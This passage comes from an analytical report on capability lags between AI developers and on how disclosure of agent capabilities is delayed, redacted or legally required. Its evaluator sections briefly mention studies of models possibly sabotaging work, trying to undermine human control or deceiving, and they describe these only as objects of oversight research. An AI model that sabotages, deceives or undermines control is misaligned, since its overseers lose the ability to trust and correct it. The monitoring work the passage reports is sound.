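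The reaction to Kimi K3 fits this reasoning. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent barely moved. Both companies also develop open-weight models, but they have other businesses, their own computing infrastructure and many existing customers, while Zhipu AI and MiniMax depend much more on selling models. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar split among drug companies. A rival's success encouraged companies that used the same technology and discouraged those competing for the same patients.

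Start-ups that build products on another company's model also risk having their supplier become a competitor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) describes this risk for companies that use Anthropic's models to make industry-specific tools. A stronger model improves their products, but investors may hesitate to fund them if Anthropic could soon sell the same thing.

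When agents threaten an established company's products, the company may invest more in agents even as its share price falls. Salesforce shares dropped more than 5% in early trading on one day of the February sell-off. By the end of July, its agent and data products were bringing in nearly $3.9 billion a year, more than triple the year before, and it was working with Anthropic to build Claude into its sales software. Salesforce had been selling agents since 2024, so the sell-off didn't start this work, but it gave the company little reason to stop.

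## How quickly rivals match agent capabilities, and by what route

Developers rarely reveal what they spend on agents, but anyone can measure the capability lag, which is the time between a leader's model first reaching a score and a rival's model matching it. A short lag means that leads don't last long, but the rival may have caught up without learning anything from the leader. Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

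### How to measure a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a simple formula:

gap = D − T

An open-weight model's lag is the time from when a closed model first scored at least as well to the open-weight model's release. In June 2026, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index that combines several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so GLM-5.2 had caught up with a former leader but was nine points behind the current one.

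A follower's lag grows every day until its next release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lags at release varied widely, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It averaged over every day in that period to avoid relying on single releases. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of its data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least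 5% of the samples. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

The stricter figure fits Epoch AI's other results better. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points on its index, and the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An 8-point gap is therefore about seven months of progress (8/14 × 12 = 6.9).

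The trend in the lag is even less certain than its size. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extrapolated a shrinking gap on one index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December, but did not trust this forecast because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model about three months behind on a related index.

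### Lags on different kinds of task

The most relevant estimate for agents uses METR's time horizons, on which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. If closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, the leader's horizon is 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times the follower's, so a leader at 12 hours would face a follower at about 7 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would leave the follower at about 5 hours, so the gap in ability can widen even if the lag stays constant. METR skips some releases and tests others late, so not every match can be dated precisely.

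The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether open-weight models' lag behind closed models depends on task length. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow hacking tasks and on multi-step simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but only a model released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such tests. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

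CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026, so it lagged less in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's results show the opposite, with Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reporting a longer lag in hacking than Epoch AI had found overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

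| Kind of task | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Time horizons | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
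| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

### Training to the test

A developer trains to the test when it prepares a model for a benchmark's tasks, or very similar ones, and the score rises more than the model's general ability. A follower that does this looks closer to the leader than it is. If scores rise 14 points a year, for example, a follower that gained 3 points this way would look 2.6 months closer.

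Rivals' scores are harder to match on private benchmarks because developers cannot practise on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 8 private benchmarks with 9 public ones and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The two sets may differ in other ways, such as the subjects they cover, but Epoch AI also suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests.

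Developers can also choose which tests to report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Raschka's calculation put it 95 days behind at release. Other errors make the lag look too long. For example, AISI did not adapt its test set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

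### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published the model's scores and said it had used reinforcement learning, but kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on its method.

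DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, by Raschka's count, but only 34 days after the full version of o1, which Epoch AI lists under 17 December. The lag depends on the test as well as the starting point. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, no open-weight model, including R1, had caught up with o1-preview eleven months after its release.

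DeepSeek had started work in this direction before o1-preview appeared. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1, along with results in mathematics. It previewed R1 in November, 69 days after o1-preview. OpenAI's success may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into a method it was already developing. Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1, which could mean that o1 had spurred both companies or that both were already close.

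### A research agent copied in a day

Rivals can copy a scaffold much faster than a trained model. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave its engineers 24 hours to build an open version and published the result on 4 February. Their agent scored 55% on GAIA, a test of questions that require browsing and other tools, compared with OpenAI's reported 67%.

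The engineers already had a library for building agents, and they borrowed a web browser and a file reader from an earlier Microsoft project. They ran the agent on OpenAI's own o1, which worked better for them than R1. OpenAI's launch gave them a goal and a target score, and they could assemble most of the rest from existing parts. They couldn't copy OpenAI's reinforcement learning on browsing tasks in a day, which probably explains much of the remaining 12-point gap.

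### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 129 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would withhold the weights for another two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that, like Mythos, it could build complete software attacks without human help.

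GLM-5.3 was not necessarily as good as Mythos. Barry found it level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. Anthropic also had an interest in stressing the danger of a competitor that gives its models away.

Zhipu AI had a strong foundation by April. It released GLM-5.1 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and about two weeks later Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, singled out that model's hacking ability. GLM-5.2 followed in June. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on general data. Axios reported that this included practice at finding security flaws.

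Anthropic's announcement could have influenced that choice of practice tasks. Zhipu AI knew about Mythos, since Baptista and Chen reported that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access. But companies were already training models to write software, the skill behind Mythos's hacking ability, so Zhipu AI might have reached a similar result at about the same time without the announcement.

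### What each route gives a rival

**Papers and open code** give a rival the method but not the chips, data or engineers to carry it out. They help most when the method needs few of these resources, as with a scaffold. Other developers learned from R1's paper that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers could teach a strong base model to reason. A small laboratory could try this on a small model within days but could not train a model comparable to R1.

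**Open weights** give a rival the finished model, which it can run, modify and train further. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data, so a rival usually can't rebuild the model from scratch, but it may not need to. Zhipu AI turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in about two months. GLM-5.2's licence let other firms train it further, so a rival with suitable training tasks could have started from the same model.

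**Distillation** means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek measured its effect by training the same mid-sized model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73% after training on material generated with DeepSeek's R1 model. Conditions for distillation were close to ideal because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning. A company that distils from a closed model often sees only a summary of the reasoning or the final answer.

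Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. A White House memo of April 2026 argued that models made by unauthorised distillation look comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic replied that this had been true until a few months earlier but no longer always held. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a leading system, but that Chinese developers also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power of their own.

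Differences in spending suggest that followers get outside help. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with so much less computing power would probably fall more than a few months behind if it had to discover everything itself. The comparison doesn't show by what route the help came, and some of the difference comes from the cost of serving Anthropic's many customers.

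Researchers who change companies bring practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals in mid-2025, after releasing a disappointing model. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 155.3 scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 62 days earlier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so nobody can tell how much of its recovery came from the new staff.

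**Leaks** can transfer anything from a rumour, like the one that set off OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, to a whole model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

In **independent discovery**, rivals learn nothing from each other. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known example. Christiano recalled that several people found the technique separately within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. The outside discoverers all had access to GPT-3 and needed only to experiment with it.

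The technique still spread slowly. Google researchers published the paper that made it famous in January 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Christiano attributed the delay to limited access and to the technique not yet working very well. Publication therefore probably sped up adoption, though people didn't need the paper to discover the technique.

### Is knowing that it can be done most of the help?

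If rivals mainly needed to know that a capability was possible, they would catch up almost as fast when a developer announced only the result as when it also published the full method. They would also tend to start work after the announcement.

| Leader's result | What outsiders learned | Follower | Time taken | Had the follower begun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Scores and access, but no method | Open-weight models | No close match after 7 months | Yes, with weaker models |
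| o1-preview, September 2024 | Scores and the general approach | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days, on one index | Yes |
| R1, January 2025 | Weights and method | Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 | Up to 7 months, on WeirdML | Yes |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Scores and a working product | Hugging Face | 2 days, for a weaker copy | Yes, with its software library |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Scores and examples | GLM-5.3 | 129 days, for a similar ability | Yes |

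GPT-4 is the clearest evidence against the claim that rivals can match a capability once they know it is possible. Everyone knew from March 2023 that such a model was possible, but a speaker on ChinaTalk, a publication about technology and China, said after November 2023 that no open model came close and the gap was widening. Developers with few chips could gradually improve known techniques, but they could not train a model of that size just because they knew it would work.

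DeepSeek followed o1-preview with R1 in about four months, without knowing OpenAI's method. After DeepSeek published R1's method and weights, other Chinese developers took up to seven months to roughly match DeepSeek on WeirdML. This gives no sign that publishing a method makes rivals catch up much faster. It doesn't show that publishing was useless either, because those developers had their own release schedules and DeepSeek had updated R1 in the meantime.

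The claim holds up best when a rival already has everything else it needs, as OpenAI did when it heard the Navier–Stokes rumour and Hugging Face's engineers did when they built their scaffold. To train a new generation of agents, a rival also needs suitable tasks, computing power and months of work, which the news doesn't provide.

In all five cases, the follower had begun related work before the news, so the news could have changed how much effort it made or which tasks it chose, but not whether it entered the field. The table also leaves out any rival that saw a result and decided it was too far behind to try.

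### Two readings of a short lag

A short lag could mean that disclosure helps rivals copy a leader quickly, or that they were so close that disclosure made little difference. The lag alone cannot distinguish between these, because the effect of disclosure depends on when the rival would otherwise have caught up:

time saved by disclosure = lag without disclosure − observed lag

Suppose a rival matches a new agent after four months. Disclosure saved it eight months if it would otherwise have needed a year, but only about two weeks if it would have needed four and a half months. A researcher who saw only the release dates would record the same four-month lag in both cases.

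When one leading closed developer quickly matches another's agent capabilities, the more plausible explanation is usually that it was already working on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, came out only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Developers with much less computing power are harder to judge. They were often already at work too, but they spend so much less that they probably also benefited from others' papers, weights or outputs.

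The Mythos case gives a rough way to separate the effect of publishing results from that of giving rivals access to a model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos, so outsiders generally couldn't distil from it. If access to the leading model were essential, Zhipu AI should have taken unusually long to respond, but it announced GLM-5.3 after about as many days as DeepSeek had taken to follow o1-preview. The test is weak because Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, and Zhipu AI could have learned from that model instead.

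Published scores probably account for little of the help that followers receive, because a rival can't distil from a score, such as a time horizon, or train it further. This fits Christiano's guess that publishing evaluations speeds up progress only modestly. A score for an unreleased model could help rivals more if the evaluator also described the tasks on which the model had improved, because they could start building similar training tasks months earlier.

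## How disclosure is required, delayed or limited in practice

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explained that the company generally kept its capabilities research private because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By December 2026, the company was publishing measurements of models it had not yet released. Anthropic and OpenAI now reveal much more about what their agents can do, but they still keep most of their training methods secret.

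### What developers publish about their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to "encourage a norm of public disclosure".

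The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added measures such as how researchers spent their time, lines of code changed and experiments run. Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) highlighted the uneven results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. A rival could use these figures to decide which research tasks to hand to agents first, whereas a single benchmark score would be of little help.

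Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before further training, so a lower figure is better. It leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which gives agents much of their skill. Pachocki suggested that each company commit not to go below certain levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

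Anthropic answered 12 days later with its own curve. Kaplan (2026) released it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three points on the curve represent unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

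The two curves mainly show rivals where they stand relative to each other. Kaplan and Pachocki want companies to use this information to slow down together, and Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this requires each company to see the others' progress. But a company that isn't willing to slow down can use the same information to see how far behind it is. So far, the only visible response to OpenAI's disclosure has been another company's disclosure, and neither company has said whether it changed its training plans.

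Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed at the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Developers with fewer chips learned from this that a leading model can be trained with less computing power than many people thought, but they did not learn how Anthropic did it.

Anthropic's reasons for openness have changed since 2023. It now sells leading agents, so rivals can test them whether or not it publishes scores. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for companies to slow down, and the public can't judge that proposal without knowing how fast the companies are moving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing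 power.

Anthropic keeps many details private. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, and gives computing power and training as examples. Similarly, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI names its web crawler but does not disclose the five largest public datasets behind its model. A list of data sources is know-how that a competitor could use directly.

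### What outside evaluators may publish

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In late 2026, evaluators also began to work inside AI companies, where they can see far more than a finished model. Their right to publish determines what the public learns from them.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can redact information that is not public. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. For its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

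A case from August 2026 shows how much an evaluator's access to private information can add to public disclosure. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

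A rival would have gained little from learning that the speed-up was 1.97 rather than just "below 2". The difference mattered to the public because Anthropic had set its threshold at roughly a doubling. The correction therefore improved public understanding without disclosing the training data or the methods behind the estimate.

Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The October assessment was different, probably because it examined how Anthropic does research, which is much closer to know-how than a model's behaviour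 is.

METR has publicly criticised a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also reviewed the redactions in a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, comparing the public version with the original and considering whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for each kind of cut.

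OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control. Under the agreement, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

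OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of partners but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Evaluators that know about unreleased models can also leak that information. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

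Redactions can slow the spread of safety methods as well as capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so their researchers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, which would also let outside scientists check the evaluators. She accepts some limits. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, it described its methods but kept its prompts and code private.

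### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union require large developers to report on serious risks from their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines how these rules apply to models that companies use for their own research, engineering and safety work.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
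|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Published by the company | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| Sent to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Similar summaries every three months | Fuller model reports, including how companies use models in AI development |
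| Trade secrets | Companies may redact them | Companies may redact them | Officials must keep them confidential |

None of the three requires companies to publish standard scores for their agents. A Californian developer could report that it had assessed a model's ability to cause a catastrophe, and summarise the result, without revealing the model's time horizon or training methods. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models companies should disclose or make public.

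Under California's law, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full version for five years. The company's quarterly summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity, and these reports go to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign.

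California's definition of a frontier model may exclude some of the most capable agents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If McCandlish's figures count computing power the same way, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, though some were among the best in the world. Anthropic reports on them anyway, but a company less willing to disclose could avoid publishing risk assessments for an efficient but very capable model. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

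These laws probably do little to inform rivals, because the most sensitive reports go to officials. Nearly all the recent disclosures about agents' role in research, including the loss curves, were voluntary. OpenAI has proposed legally requiring companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Requiring this of every company would remove one disadvantage of openness, which is that a company reveals its position while its rivals stay silent.

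### Five ways to disclose a capability

A developer that wants to inform the public without helping or provoking rivals can delay a disclosure, leave out details or restrict its audience. Disclosure can affect rivals' investment by proving that a capability is feasible, showing rivals where they stand, sharing know-how, or creating pressure from customers and investors. The table shows which of these four effects each option prevents.

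| Option | Routes it closes | What the public loses | Evidence on whether it restrains rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | None | Nothing | Not designed to restrain them |
| Delay | All four, until publication | Up-to-date knowledge | No test in AI |
| Aggregated figures | Most know-how, and part of relative position | Details of particular models or companies | No test in AI |
| Results without methods | Most know-how | The ability to check results | Weak, since rivals have caught up within months |
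| Confidential reports | All four, if nothing leaks | Almost everything | Theoretical models only |

Full publication is most useful for safety methods, which Cotra wants competitors to copy. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may improve its own practices when a competitor publicly demonstrates better ones. But safety methods can also improve capabilities. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the example of alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as intended. These techniques reduce risk but also make the model more useful, so a company that publishes them may help its rivals build better agents.

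Delaying disclosure keeps that help from rivals for a while. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to their public ones, and publish the information a little later. This would stop competitors from learning about a new training run well before the release. But public information about agents quickly goes out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the time a company publishes a three-month-old figure, its best agents will have a horizon about 1.8 times as long. A delay also makes it harder for companies to check that their rivals are keeping to a joint slowdown.

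Delaying disclosure probably has the most effect for unreleased models, because rivals can't yet test them for themselves. METR's practice of publishing time horizons only for public models already delays disclosure in this way.

Charnock and colleagues worry more about disclosing information about computing power than about disclosing most capability scores. If a company moves many of its chips from serving customers to running its own research agents, it may be automating AI research. The public has good reason to want to know this, but rivals "may feel compelled to accelerate" their own automation in response. Charnock and colleagues don't cite a case of this happening. They recommend that companies publish only broad or normalised figures, such as growth relative to an earlier date, and give the details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

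Such figures can reveal more than they seem to. OpenAI's September post reported what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. If A is the original allocation to Astra and B the allocation to other models, then:

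0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A, so a rival can work out that Astra models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. An average across several companies would also reveal information. If four companies' agents have an average time horizon of 30 hours and one company's agents are at 20, that company can calculate that the other three average about 33 hours and that it is behind.

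Charnock and colleagues also list four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little risk to companies. Three concern safeguards, human review and responses to worrying behaviour, and rivals would probably learn little about capabilities from them. The fourth is a broad account of how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones. It would let outsiders see a dangerous jump in abilities before a release, but it would also let rivals see how far ahead the company was. The risk to the company depends on how close the race is, which Charnock and colleagues don't consider.

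Companies with closed models usually publish results without methods. This withholds most know-how, but the disclosure can still affect rivals' investment in other ways, and outsiders have difficulty checking the company's figures. OpenAI kept its method for o1-preview secret, yet DeepSeek followed with R1 in about four months, although secrecy may still have slowed DeepSeek down. An evaluator can make up for some of the missing detail, as METR did when it corrected the impression left by Anthropic's "factor of 2" statement.

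Confidential reporting limits disclosure the most. Kolt and colleagues propose that companies tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, while other developers and independent experts receive only information about risks and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute such information to receive any, which gives them a reason to take part. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central office that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass important reports to defenders, such as agencies and companies able to respond. In Ding's model, adding such a confidential channel sharply reduces rivals' pursuit of a capability.

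That result depends on secrecy, and even an inaccurate rumour led OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A regulator may also be unable to tell whether a report is complete. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate a risk if outsiders cannot inspect its models. They think companies have only weak reasons to mislead, because written records could later expose them. But this deters companies only if someone checks, and in drug development, regulators barely enforced the 2007 law on trial results.

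Evaluators with inside access could check confidential reports for a regulator, although their contracts currently let the companies decide much of that access. Lawmakers could also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress ask for METR's full assessment of Anthropic and backed a proposal to subpoena the company. Legislators would then see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but rivals would not if Congress kept it secret.
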